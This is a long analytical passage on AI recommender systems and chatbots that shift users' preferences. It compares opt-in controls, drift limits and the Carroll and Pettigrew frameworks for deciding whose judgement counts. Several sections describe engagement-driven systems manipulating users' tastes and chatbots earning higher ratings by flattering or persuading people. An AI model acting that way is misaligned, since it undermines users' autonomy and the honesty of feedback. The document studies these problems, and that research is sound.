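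*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case that the Dutch organization Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram had a feed that wasn't based on profiling, but it was hard to find, and the apps switched people back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved between sections. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to save users' choice. The judges held that having to choose "again and again" led to "choice fatigue" and infringed users' autonomy.

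Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but made them for most Dutch users about three months after the ruling. An appeal court upheld the order in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. DSA Observatory's *Platforms still use manipulative design despite DSA rules* also reports limited access to non-profiled feeds on TikTok and Snapchat.

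Checking that a control exists is not enough to find such problems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes Meta's auditors, who inspected Facebook and reported that users could select their preferred recommender option at any time and that it was "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam court found that it was not directly and easily accessible on Facebook's home page. According to *Beyond the Checkbox*, the audits overlook how people experience these controls, including whether they notice any change in what they see.

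Fabbri gives no figures for how many people choose the non-profiled feed. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on how often users change their recommender settings, including how often they switch to a non-profiled feed. Fabbri leaves open whether people would use such controls even if platforms designed them well.

### How many people use controls

Lawsuits in the United States have produced better figures for other controls. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collects internal company data from cases over harm to children and teenagers.

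| Control | On by default? | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily time-limit reminders | Yes | 77–91% |
| TikTok reminders to take a break | No | about 1.5% |
| TikTok sleep reminders | No | 0.7–1.8% |
| Instagram break reminders, teenagers | No | 0.4% |
| Instagram "Not Interested" button | Used post by post | 0.029% |

Of these, the button comes closest to letting users name a direction, and hardly anyone used it. If a similar share of users opted in to changes of taste, the exemption would leave the feeds of about 99 users in 100 under the ordinary penalty, and the objections about status quo bias and discovery would still apply to them.

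These figures are weaker evidence about what people want. Only 37 percent of TikTok users knew the screen-time tools existed, and one of the plaintiffs' experts counted seven steps to adjust the settings. Between 20 and 59 percent of users told TikTok they wanted more such tools. The numbers come largely from the plaintiffs' experts, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. Most of the controls also limit screen time, which is different from asking to like something new.

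However, by March 2025, about 2.6 million TikTok users in the EU had filtered out particular words or hashtags. Chapman and Steinberg say this total can't be interpreted without more detail, but it does show that many people will name something they want less of.

The high figure for default reminders doesn't prove consent either, because people may keep a setting because they like it or because they never looked at it. TikTok found in its own research that 91 percent of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that told them to take a break. A company that switched on "help me broaden my tastes" for everyone could report a large number of participants even though most of them had not asked for it.

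Companies also have a reason to keep some of these controls weak. According to documents cited in the litigation, TikTok's leaders would accept screen-time tools for minors and heavy users only if the tools reduced time on the app by no more than 5 percent. Granting a user's request to lose a taste for outrage may reduce that user's time on the app by much more.

People do say they want a different default. YouGov polled 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland before the 2024 European elections. According to a May 2024 press release from People vs Big Tech, 61 percent wanted platforms to stop profiling by default and 9 percent were opposed. People vs Big Tech campaigns for this change and helped commission the poll. The result is compatible with the low use of controls, since a person can want a better default without wanting to spend time changing settings.

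### Feeds that people steer

In newer systems, people describe what they want in ordinary language. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people write a description of their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. They then randomly assigned each person either to an interview with a language model or to written instructions for improving the description on their own. The interview covered what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what made a post useful or unwelcome.

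Of those who had the interview, 48 percent preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29 percent preferred the earlier feed, and 23 percent were neutral. In the other group, preferences split almost evenly. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people strongly want custom feeds but have trouble foreseeing the choices involved. People who struggle to describe the posts they want now will probably find it harder to describe the tastes they want to have next year.

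An interview might help with that too, but it could also influence the answer. The thinking-partner chatbot described earlier shifted people's value priorities without arguing for anything. A system that helped a listener work out which tastes to acquire could do the same, and the listener would then consent to a direction that the system had partly shaped.

*PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) tested the later steps of reviewing and repairing a feed. The system, also built on Bluesky, keeps a visible list of the user's stated preferences, and its fullest version explains why each post appeared and lets people undo changes. Ten participants compared three versions with increasing control. They tended to set a general direction first, react to individual posts as they read, and open the list later to fix mistakes. They did not always find that more controls felt like more work,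 and their trust depended more on seeing the feed respond than on how much they could express.

Seven of the ten participants found that the system had misunderstood why they reacted to a post. Quick reactions also led to what Goyal and colleagues call "preference debt", a buildup of old rules that no longer match what the person wants and need cleaning up. Old requests would cause the same problem in an opt-in design, which is a practical reason to let them expire. With so few participants, the study can identify such problems but can't show how common they are.

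Neither experiment measured whether anyone's tastes changed. The closest evidence is the electronic music trial by Porcaro and Gómez, but its participants had joined a study and had not asked to acquire the taste.

### What people want from AI

The idea that AI should influence people only when they ask has some support among users. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who each described in a few sentences how an AI language model should behave. Of all the categories of behaviour identified in the answers, AI that tries to influence its users drew the most opposition. About 18 percent of respondents (265 people) rejected it, while 12 people wanted it.

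The 18 percent figure could overstate or understate concern about persuasion. The category also covers bias, so it includes people who only wanted neutral answers and may not have been thinking about persuasion. Nobody asked the respondents about influence directly, and most of the other 82 percent didn't mention it, so they can't be counted as approving of it. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

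Some of those who objected wanted AI to "leave the decision to the human", which an opt-in rule would respect. Others would allow exceptions on request. One wanted an AI that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguished between what AI should do by default and what it may do when asked. But a request to sound human is easy to judge and withdraw, because the user hears the result in the next reply. A listener who asks for a new taste may wait months for the result, and will then judge it by that new taste.

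## Limiting how far preferences may drift

An opt-in rule does nothing for the many people who never change their settings. A limit on drift would cover them automatically. The system could change a person's tastes by a certain amount without penalty, but no further. A listener might come across jazz and start to enjoy it, but a feed could not keep reshaping their tastes for as long as doing so increased its reward.

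Carroll and colleagues came close to this idea in 2022, when they described the shifts they trusted as a "trust region" within which a system's behaviour is safe. But their training objective penalizes even the smallest departure from a baseline.

### Penalties and limits compared

Suppose a system gains engagement by shifting a listener's taste, and the gain peaks when the shift reaches 1. With no restriction, it will shift the taste by 1. The table shows what it would do with three different listeners under a penalty of 3 points per unit of shift, and under a limit of 0.5.

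| Engagement gained from a shift of size s | Shift under the penalty | Shift under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2s − s² | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6s − 3s² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12s − 6s² | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Under the penalty, the system keeps changing a listener's preferences until the penalty for a little more change would exceed the gain. It therefore changes listeners most when the gain is largest, and those listeners most need protection. The limit stops the change at 0.5, however profitable the listener is.

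The limit does worse for the listener in the top row. Shifting that person's taste by 0.5 brings in only 0.75 points, so the penalty would have prevented it, but under the limit the system gains those points with nothing deducted. A system trained on engagement will tend to use its whole allowance on whichever changes raise engagement most. If it uses all 0.5 to give someone a taste for celebrity gossip, it can't also shift their taste toward jazz. Designers no longer have to judge each taste, but the changes are selected for engagement rather than chosen by the listener.

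Researchers faced a similar problem in stopping robots from disrupting their surroundings while doing a job. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argue that fixed constraints work well if designers know exactly what to forbid, but are too inflexible as a general rule. A robot that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. Under a penalty, a large enough reward for the omelette can outweigh the broken eggs. The same argument applies to Charlie and his therapy chatbot. If he needs a shift of 2 to recover from his unhealthy patterns of thought, a limit of 0.5 stops the chatbot a quarter of the way, however much good the rest would do him.

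In 2024, Carroll and colleagues examined the strictest possible limit, under which people's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system. Within that limit, the system maximizes how people rate events as they happen. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy is to do nothing. A useful limit therefore has to let the system change preferences somewhat, and designers have to decide how to measure that change.

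### The bounded-influence rule

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far preferences may drift, alongside their rule about factual errors. They regard preference change as natural and object only to large or rapid shifts that a system causes, especially when these leave people worse off. Their example is a recommender that shows more and more short, fast videos because people enjoy them, and gradually shortens viewers' attention spans.

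The rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under a baseline:

Δₜ = d( E[uₜ | system], E[uₜ | baseline] )

Here uₜ is the person's preferences at step t, E is the average over all the ways those preferences might develop, and d is a measure of distance. The rule then sets two limits:

Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, and Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran call B the influence budget. They present δ as a limit on the speed of change and B as a limit on its total amount, but the formulas don't quite impose either limit.

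The listener's natural tastes are 0.9 for pop and 0.4 for jazz, and under the jazz feed they become 0.6 and 1.2, a straight-line distance of about 0.85. Suppose this shift happens in five equal monthly steps and the tastes then stay constant. The monthly distances from the natural tastes are 0.17, 0.34, 0.51, 0.68 and 0.85, which add up to 2.6. Every later month adds another 0.85, although the tastes no longer change. With a budget of 10, the total reaches 9.4 in month 13 and exceeds the budget in month 14.

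Any lasting change eventually exhausts the budget in this way, and a fixed budget permits less change the longer the period it covers. Over ten years, a budget of 10 allows an average distance of only 0.08, about a tenth of the listener's change. Adding up distances makes sense if each month in the changed state does further harm, as it might for someone dependent on a companion app, but it makes little sense for a love of jazz.

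The budget also gives the system a reason to reverse what it has done. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, where the robot does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure for as long as it stays intact. The robot therefore does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. A feed running out of budget would likewise have to wean the listener off jazz, even if the listener loved it.

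The monthly cap has a different fault. It limits distance from the baseline rather than the change in each month. With δ at 0.2, the listener's monthly steps of 0.17 are small enough, but the second puts the listener 0.34 from the baseline, which is over the cap. The listener could therefore never come to love jazz, however slowly. Yet the cap would let a system move someone from 0.2 on one side of the baseline to 0.2 on the other in a single month, a shift of 0.4.

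A simple repair is to keep δ as a ceiling on the gap between the person's actual and baseline tastes, and replace the budget with a real speed limit on how much that gap can change from one month to the next. With a ceiling of 1 and a speed limit of 0.2 a month, the listener could come to love jazz in five months, go on loving it indefinitely, and return to pop later if they wanted to.

### Opposite shifts that cancel out

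The rule compares averages, so it can miss large changes in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a feed, someone would stay at the political centre, scored as 0. The feed is equally likely to move them to 0.8 or −0.8. Their expected position is still 0, so the rule detects no influence, even though they are certain to end up far from the centre.

Designers could instead compare the whole spread of outcomes with the spread under the baseline. This is better than comparing individual outcomes and averaging the distances, because tastes vary by chance even when no system is involved, and averaging would count that variation as influence. The Wasserstein distance, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest for preferences represented as probabilities, is the average distance that outcomes would have to move to turn one spread into the other. In the political example it is 0.8, and it is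 zero if the feed leaves the spread unchanged.

### Resetting the baseline

A limit on how far preferences may drift depends on a forecast of what a person would prefer without the system. The longer they use the system, the less reliable that forecast becomes. After five years, hardly anyone could say what music a listener would otherwise have been playing. A company could avoid the problem by resetting the baseline to the user's current tastes every month.

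The limit then no longer accounts for earlier drift. An allowance of 0.1 a month permits a shift of 2.0 in 20 months, enough to take the listener's taste for jazz from 0.4 to 2.4. The drift that the limit was meant to prevent would happen even though the feed stayed within its allowance every month.

Resetting the baseline works better with a penalty than with a cap. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a baseline that compares acting with not acting at each step. A robot is then penalized once for moving the vase, rather than for as long as the vase stays whole, so it has no reason to put the vase back. Twenty monthly shifts of 0.1 would still incur twenty penalties, whereas a monthly cap would allow them all.

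A limit could apply to the running total of these monthly movements. If the limit were 1, the listener's change would use 0.85 of it and could then last for good. But returning to pop would use another 0.85 and only 0.15 would be left, so the feed could not help the listener return if they came to regret the change.

Whether a system should undo its effects depends on why it caused them. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish a task's results from the steps taken to achieve them. A robot that rescues a vase should leave it safe, but one that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, in case the wind knocks something over. A language app might likewise get someone to practise by giving them a taste for badges and daily streaks. Once they speak the language, the app should ideally wean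 them off the badges without undoing what they learned, but a limit based only on how far the person has changed would treat both effects the same way.

Frequently resetting the baseline can also miss delayed effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. A feed could cause a similar delayed effect by getting someone to follow partisan accounts in March that change their opinions in June. To catch this, designers would have to simulate the later effects of each recommendation, which requires the forecast that resetting was meant to avoid.

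Doing nothing is also not always a safe baseline once a system is in use. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that stops acting on a motorway will probably crash. A companion app that suddenly went silent might seriously harm a lonely person who relied on it, so a baseline that began from that silence would be a poor standard for judging what the app does next.

### How large the limit should be

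Kanwal and Tran leave open the sizes of δ and B, the distance measure, and the baseline. These choices affect one another. The listener's change is 0.85 when measured in a straight line, but 1.1 if the designer adds up the changes in pop and jazz, as Kanwal and Tran also suggest. A ceiling of 1 would allow the change under the first measure but not the second.

They also suggest comparing what people would choose in some fixed situation. Under the choice rule with β = 1, the listener would pick jazz over pop 38 percent of the time with their natural tastes and 65 percent after the jazz feed. Those figures are easier to interpret than a distance of 0.85. But if a feed made someone crave both kinds of music twice as much, the comparison would show only how their choice between the two had changed, not that they now found it hard to stop listening.

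One way to choose a limit is to find out how much preferences move when no system is steering them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this for moral judgements. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They gave eight facts about each patient, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes.

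The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about 45 hours apart. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts randomly reordered each time so that people would not recognize them. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

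People can change their answers without changing their preferences. Under the choice rule with β = 1, a person who always preferred one patient by 1.4 would still pick the other 20 percent of the time. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, partly because people changed their answers more often when they found the choice difficult. But the choice rule predicts that too, since randomness reverses a choice more often when the difference between the options is small.

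Other results are clearer evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). Among the 153 people who were in the less stable half of the sample on both of the study's measures, predictions based on one session became less accurate over the following sessions in three of four tests.

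Some participants relied more and more on the fact they considered most important. They may have been tired or working out what they thought, and their choices alone are not enough to tell which. If the repeated questions helped them form a view, the study itself influenced their preferences, even though nobody was steering them.

The experiment's results can't be used to set a limit for a music feed, because it covered about eight days and hypothetical decisions about kidneys, and tastes in music may change much more over a year. The results do show that a limit must allow for error in measuring preferences. Suppose a listener likes jazz and pop equally, and a company estimates the gap between the two tastes from 60 choices in one month and 60 in the next. With β = 1, the two estimates will typically differ by about 0.37 even if the listener's tastes haven't changed. The company would need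 about 3,200 choices a month to distinguish a real change of 0.1 from chance. Averaging over many users would give a more precise figure, but it would not reveal whether the feed had exceeded the limit for any particular person.

Ordinary movement is also a poor guide to how much steering to allow, because random changes partly cancel out while steered ones add up. If someone's taste moves by 0.1 in a random direction each month, it will typically be about 0.45 from where it started after 20 months. A feed that pushes it by 0.1 a month in one direction will move it by 2.0 in the same time. A limit that matched the random movement would grow with the square root of time. That is far too cautious for a harmless change, since the listener would need about six years to come to love jazz.

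The limit should therefore be stricter where a mistake would do more harm. A loose limit is easy to defend for music, because a bad change does little damage and the listener can usually reverse it. A much stricter one seems right for political or religious views. Kanwal and Tran make a related proposal, that requirements should become stricter as a system becomes more persistent, personalized or influential.

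A limit on each system may still allow too much change overall. Five apps that each shift someone by 0.2 in the same direction can shift them by 1.0 together. People also influence one another. If a platform moves all of the listener's friends slightly towards jazz, their enthusiasm may move the listener further. A baseline that takes the friends' tastes as given would count that influence as natural. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such indirect effects cannot be calculated separately for each user.

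### When the baseline is harmful

A limit makes harmful change harder, but it also restricts how far a system can help someone whose preferences are already harmful. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient when existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. In those cases, they write, a system may have to intervene to preserve a person's agency.

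If someone is trying to stop gambling and their taste for it would stay at 0.9 without help, a ceiling of 0.2 on drift would let a recovery app reduce that taste only to 0.7. Raising the ceiling for everyone would let the app reduce it further, but it would also let a casino's app push equally far in the other direction.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline can depend on the setting, and that in education it might be a human tutor. Suppose a pupil's interest in maths would be 0.2 without help and 0.7 with a good human tutor, and an AI tutor raises it to 0.8. A ceiling of 0.2 on the distance from the baseline would forbid this change if the baseline is no help, because the distance is 0.6, but would allow it if the baseline is the human tutor, because the distance is then 0.1.

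The tutor baseline also turns the rule from a limit on influence into a requirement to influence people about as much as a good teacher does. An AI that left the pupil's interest at 0.2 would be 0.5 from the baseline and would break the rule by having too little influence. An AI that inspired the pupil more than the human tutor and raised their interest to 1.0 would also break it.

That may be a sensible standard for schools, where people broadly agree on what teachers should achieve and researchers can measure how much tutors change their pupils. For the gambler, the obvious human comparison is an addiction counsellor. But casino hosts also change people's tastes professionally, so a designer who picks the counsellor has already decided that the gambler should want to gamble less. Few people would object to that decision. For someone wavering about their religion, though, a priest and a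 sceptical friend would give very different baselines, and the rule doesn't help a designer choose between them.

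## Whether the earlier or the later self should judge

A priest and a sceptical friend disagree about how to help someone who is wavering about religion, partly because they picture different people the waverer could become. The waverer might be content with either outcome after reaching it, so a designer has to decide whose judgement counts. Much of the dispute about penalties depends on the same decision. Critics who say that a penalty deprives a pop listener of jazz rely on the approval the listener would give after coming to love jazz. Supporters who want to keep Bob away from conspiracy theories rely on his objections before he believes any. An opt-in rule uses the judgement of the person who makes the request, and a limit on drift uses that of the person who would have existed without the system. Penalizing only deception mostly avoids the question, but a designer still faces it whenever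 a feed changes someone without deceiving them.

### A model in which the reward changes

Engineers usually define a reinforcement learning task by the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a single fixed reward function that scores every step. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues added the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how the person rates what the system does, including beliefs and moods. An action can change θ as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can get different scores depending on which version of the person rates it.

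In Bob's case there are two versions of him, and the system has two possible actions.

| Who rates the action | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories converts him by the next step, and leaving him alone changes him back. Original Bob doesn't want to be shown them even in a future where he would enjoy them, while converted Bob wants to be shown them even if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

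A recommender trained on total engagement evaluates each step by Bob's ratings at that step. Over two steps, converting him scores −100 and then 100, a total of 0, while leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and the gap grows with each further step.

A defender of this objective might say that if conversion is so bad for Bob, he should have rated it much lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and each would keep adjusting his ratings to outweigh the other's, without end. Adding their ratings makes sense only if both use the same scale, and nothing in the model guarantees that they do.

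The total can even favour something that every version of a person rejects. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced rates them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction. Yet over ten steps inaction totals 50, while changing the person at once and keeping them changed totals 180, because the changed person rates both options higher.

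### Why the ratings cannot settle it

Diana's ratings of her AI trainer match Bob's, so no general rule based on the table alone can both protect him and get her exercising.

One could object that the table leaves out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for every kind of influence. Even if designers could, someone would still have to decide how much a false belief should count against a change that the person enjoys.

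Another response is to deny that people's basic preferences change. Pettigrew illustrates this view with someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and vintage steam trains at ninety. Perhaps this person has always wanted physical pleasure, and only their body has changed. But it is hard to identify a single preference that could explain why someone wants to stay child-free before adopting and wants above all to be a parent afterwards.

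If each person did have one true reward function, engineers would still have to find it. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to do so, and consider neither realistic. Engineers could correct people's feedback for every bias, or ask for feedback when people were fully informed, impartial and calm.

### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings count. They use "reward" for what the person's ratings add up to.

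| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong | What happens to original Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system can gain by changing them | Converted |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing | Converted |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in | Left alone |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have been without the system | The system cannot help them improve on that course | Left alone |
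| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided their preferences develop as they would have anyway | Even good influence is ruled out | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | The system ignores later costs | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | The designer has to pick | Depends on the pick |
| Efficient and unambiguously desirable | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction qualifies | Left alone |

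A system that maximizes final reward is the quickest to convert Bob. It does so even if there is only one step, because converted Bob rates that step at 100, while original Bob rates being left alone at 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, since people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering or persuading them.

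Myopic reward gives a system no incentive to change original Bob, but it favours clickbait, which pleases readers at first but later makes them distrust the site. Engineers may also find it hard to tell whether a system is myopic. YouTube's recommender once chose videos by predicting how much watching each would lead to over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up choosing as a long-horizon system would.

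Natural-shift reward scores each step by

Σ_θ P(θ at step t | no system) × R_θ(t)

where R_θ(t) is how a person with preferences θ would rate what happens at step t. Each possible version of the person counts in proportion to how likely it would be without the system. This works well for Bob because in the original example he would certainly have stayed sceptical.

If there was instead a 40 percent chance that he would have become a conspiracy theorist anyway, showing him conspiracy theories would score 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100, or −20, while doing nothing would score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100), or −34. The system would therefore convert him, although he would probably have remained a sceptic without it. It would do the same whenever that chance was above about 35 percent.

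Constrained real-time reward, the strictest limit on drift discussed earlier, would prevent this by keeping every way Bob's preferences could develop as likely as it would have been without the system. The system could still help him find a better-written article on a subject he already follows, as long as reading it didn't change what he wanted. But the same constraint would also prevent a tutor from making a pupil curious.

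### A change that every version of the person accepts

The last objective in the table allows influence without requiring the designer to say which kinds are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could come to have

Here π is the system's policy, and EU_θ(π) is the expected total of the ratings that a person with preferences θ would give to everything that happens under π. Every version of the person must rate this policy at least as highly as having the system do nothing.

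Doing nothing always meets this condition because it makes the two sides of the inequality equal. To avoid settling for inaction when something better is available, the designer looks for an efficient policy among those that qualify. A policy is efficient if no other qualifying policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

The paper's example is Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor's possible future selves, the cook and the teacher, disagree about which career is best, but both think either is better than being stuck, and so does Taylor now. Encouraging either career is therefore efficient and unambiguously desirable, though this doesn't determine which one the AI should encourage.

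Only inaction meets the condition for Bob. Original Bob gives inaction 100 points over ten steps. If the system shows him conspiracy theories even once, the total falls to −10, so he vetoes showing them. Diana's tired self vetoes the nudge in the same way, so the condition that protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch.

The condition doesn't require different versions of a person to use the same scale, as a sum of ratings does, because each version only compares the system with its absence. This is an advantage, but it also means that a slight objection has the same force as a serious one. Even versions of a person who would exist only if the system created them have a veto, so a system that can change people in more ways is allowed to do less for them. For example, if an AI could turn Taylor into someone who hated both careers, that hypothetical Taylor could block it from encouraging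 either.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a cautious approach that favours inaction or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self should decide.

### Better off as judged by themselves

According to *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022), a nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test when the person, after being nudged, would approve of the nudge if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect, and no biases or limits on their reasoning.

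Sunstein (2024) treats welfare as the real aim and people's judgements as a good but imperfect guide to it, and asks whether to use their judgements from before or after the nudge. Sugden (2018) complains that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves". The ambiguity does little harm when a cafeteria puts fruit first for customers who already want to eat well, because they approve both before and after the nudge.

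Which self judges matters much more when the nudge changes the preferences that the person judges by. In the adoption case described earlier, even a parent whom the government manipulated into adopting might later be glad of it. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test has no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with either choice. They suggest that comparing welfare directly might settle the question, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

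Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman that shows even more clearly why later approval is not enough. Deborah has a virus, and any child she conceives now would probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty because of it. If she waits three months, the danger will pass. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

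An obvious fix is to require the person to approve the change both before and after it. This rules out the manipulated adoption and protects original Bob, but it can still allow a change that leaves someone much worse off. Pettigrew shows this with a numerical example of two people deciding whether to adopt.

| Who rates the two lives | Child-free | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
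| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption passes the test. Yet after adopting, the person rates their life at 12, whereas without adopting they would have continued to rate it at 120.

### Averaging a person's selves

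Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of successive selves. The present self decides on behalf of the whole group, and should value each possible life by a weighted average of the ratings from the selves who would exist in it. A nudge is legitimate if the averages favour it both before and after the nudge, each calculated with the weights the person gives their selves at that time.

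Suppose the present self gets a weight of three quarters and the future self one quarter. For the unhappy parent, adoption scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12, or 99, and staying child-free scores 120, so the government shouldn't nudge. For the happy parent, adoption scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128, or 38, and staying child-free scores 12. Pettigrew accepts that nudging this person to adopt would be legitimate, even though they now prefer to stay child-free. The future parent rates adoption so highly that any weight above one thirtieth on the future self would be enough.

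The method can also distinguish Bob from Diana, because the weights differ even though the ratings are the same. With three quarters of the weight on original Bob, conversion scores −50 and leaving him alone scores 10. Conversion would score higher only if converted Bob had more than 55 percent of the weight. Tired Diana might give her energized self 60 percent, in which case the nudge scores 20 and inaction scores 10.

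The penalized objective from 2022 also weights several versions of a person, but the designer chooses the weights. It also counts a natural self who may never exist, and it counts future selves only at the times when they exist. On Pettigrew's account, the person concerned sets the weights, within some moral limits. Each self should usually get some weight, unless its values are abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more, and so may future selves who will live with most of the consequences. People may give less weight to a future self they find alien.

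L. A. Paul's criticism of this approach is that people facing a transformative experience often cannot know how it will change what they value, so they cannot supply a number such as 128. The criticism has less force for ordinary changes. The *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* gives the example of a job with frequent travel, which might delight someone at 20 but not at 40. Most people can foresee that change. The effects of becoming a parent are harder to foresee, though the happy parent in Pettigrew's example has learned what to expect by talking to other parents.

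Paul also worries that someone who relies on other people's reports in this way is no longer making the choice from their own point of view. This worry is greater when a company does the predicting. A platform with millions of users might forecast someone's future ratings better than the person could, but if it acts on that forecast, the person has not judged anything.

The weights are even harder to discover. Pettigrew suggests looking at what people say and choose, and at what others like them say and choose. But many people have never decided how much their future selves should count. A government may then rely on how they would decide if they thought about it, provided it has strong evidence of how they would decide. If there is no fact about how they would decide, a nudge lets the government shape its citizens' aims, which Pettigrew compares to party propaganda in schools.

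Pettigrew suggests that the same objection may apply to any "actor with very significant power over my life". A large platform could fit that description, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that people give great weight to the future selves who would watch its content the most.

### An addict, a convert and a jazz lover

A recovering addict changes more than once, so there is no single earlier or later self. A gambler may want to quit on Monday, crave a bet on Friday and regret it on Saturday. If the latest preferences always decided, a casino app that caused a relapse would have the gambler's approval on Friday night. If the earliest ones decided, the result would depend on whether the gambler wanted to quit or to bet on the day they started using the app.

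Pettigrew points out that theories of autonomy have the same difficulty. If people only need to endorse a preference while they have it, an addict can count as autonomous. But if they must endorse it beforehand, many people changed by parenthood will not count as autonomous.

Unambiguous desirability does badly here because the gambler can ask for help on Monday and veto it on Friday. Averaging does better. If the gambler rates help at 10 on six days of the week and at −20 on the seventh, the average is about 6, so help is worthwhile. But if the cravings come on six days out of seven, the average falls to about −16, and few people would conclude that the gambler should be left to gamble. The average could still favour help if it included the years of recovery that might follow. Most people would also say that a craving deserves less weight because it is a craving, however often it comes.

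Religious conversion is a harder case because neither self is necessarily impaired. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) gives Saint Augustine's moral and spiritual transformation after a friend's death as an example of a transformative experience. A believer may see such a change as discovering the truth, while an atheist may attribute it to grief. If a chatbot nudged an undecided person towards faith, they might be grateful afterwards, but they might be equally grateful for a nudge away from it. Judging by later approval would therefore justify both nudges, while requiring the change to be unambiguously desirable would rule out both if each possible self objected to the other's life.

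Averaging would give a worrying answer. If the convert's ratings were like the happy parent's, giving them any weight above one thirtieth would justify the nudge. A nudge toward a sect that produced ecstatic devotion would be easier to justify than one toward a parish that left people mildly content. The waverer could refuse the nudge by giving the convert a weight of only 2 percent, so the decision would depend on a number that hardly anyone has thought about. A company has good reason not to steer people either way, since it would be using its power to settle a question on which its users reasonably disagree. It can still let a chatbot answer the waverer's questions about both options.

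The jazz lover's case resembles the convert's on a smaller scale, but much of the conflict between the earlier and later selves depends on jazz replacing pop. The listener at first values jazz at 0.2 and pop at 1.0, and later values jazz at 1.2. If jazz replaces pop, the original listener loses 0.8 on every song and vetoes the change. If the feed instead adds a jazz song to the end of an evening of pop, the original listener gains 0.2 and the later one gains 1.2. That addition is unambiguously desirable as long as no other possible version of the listener dislikes jazz, even if it eventually changes what the listener wants.

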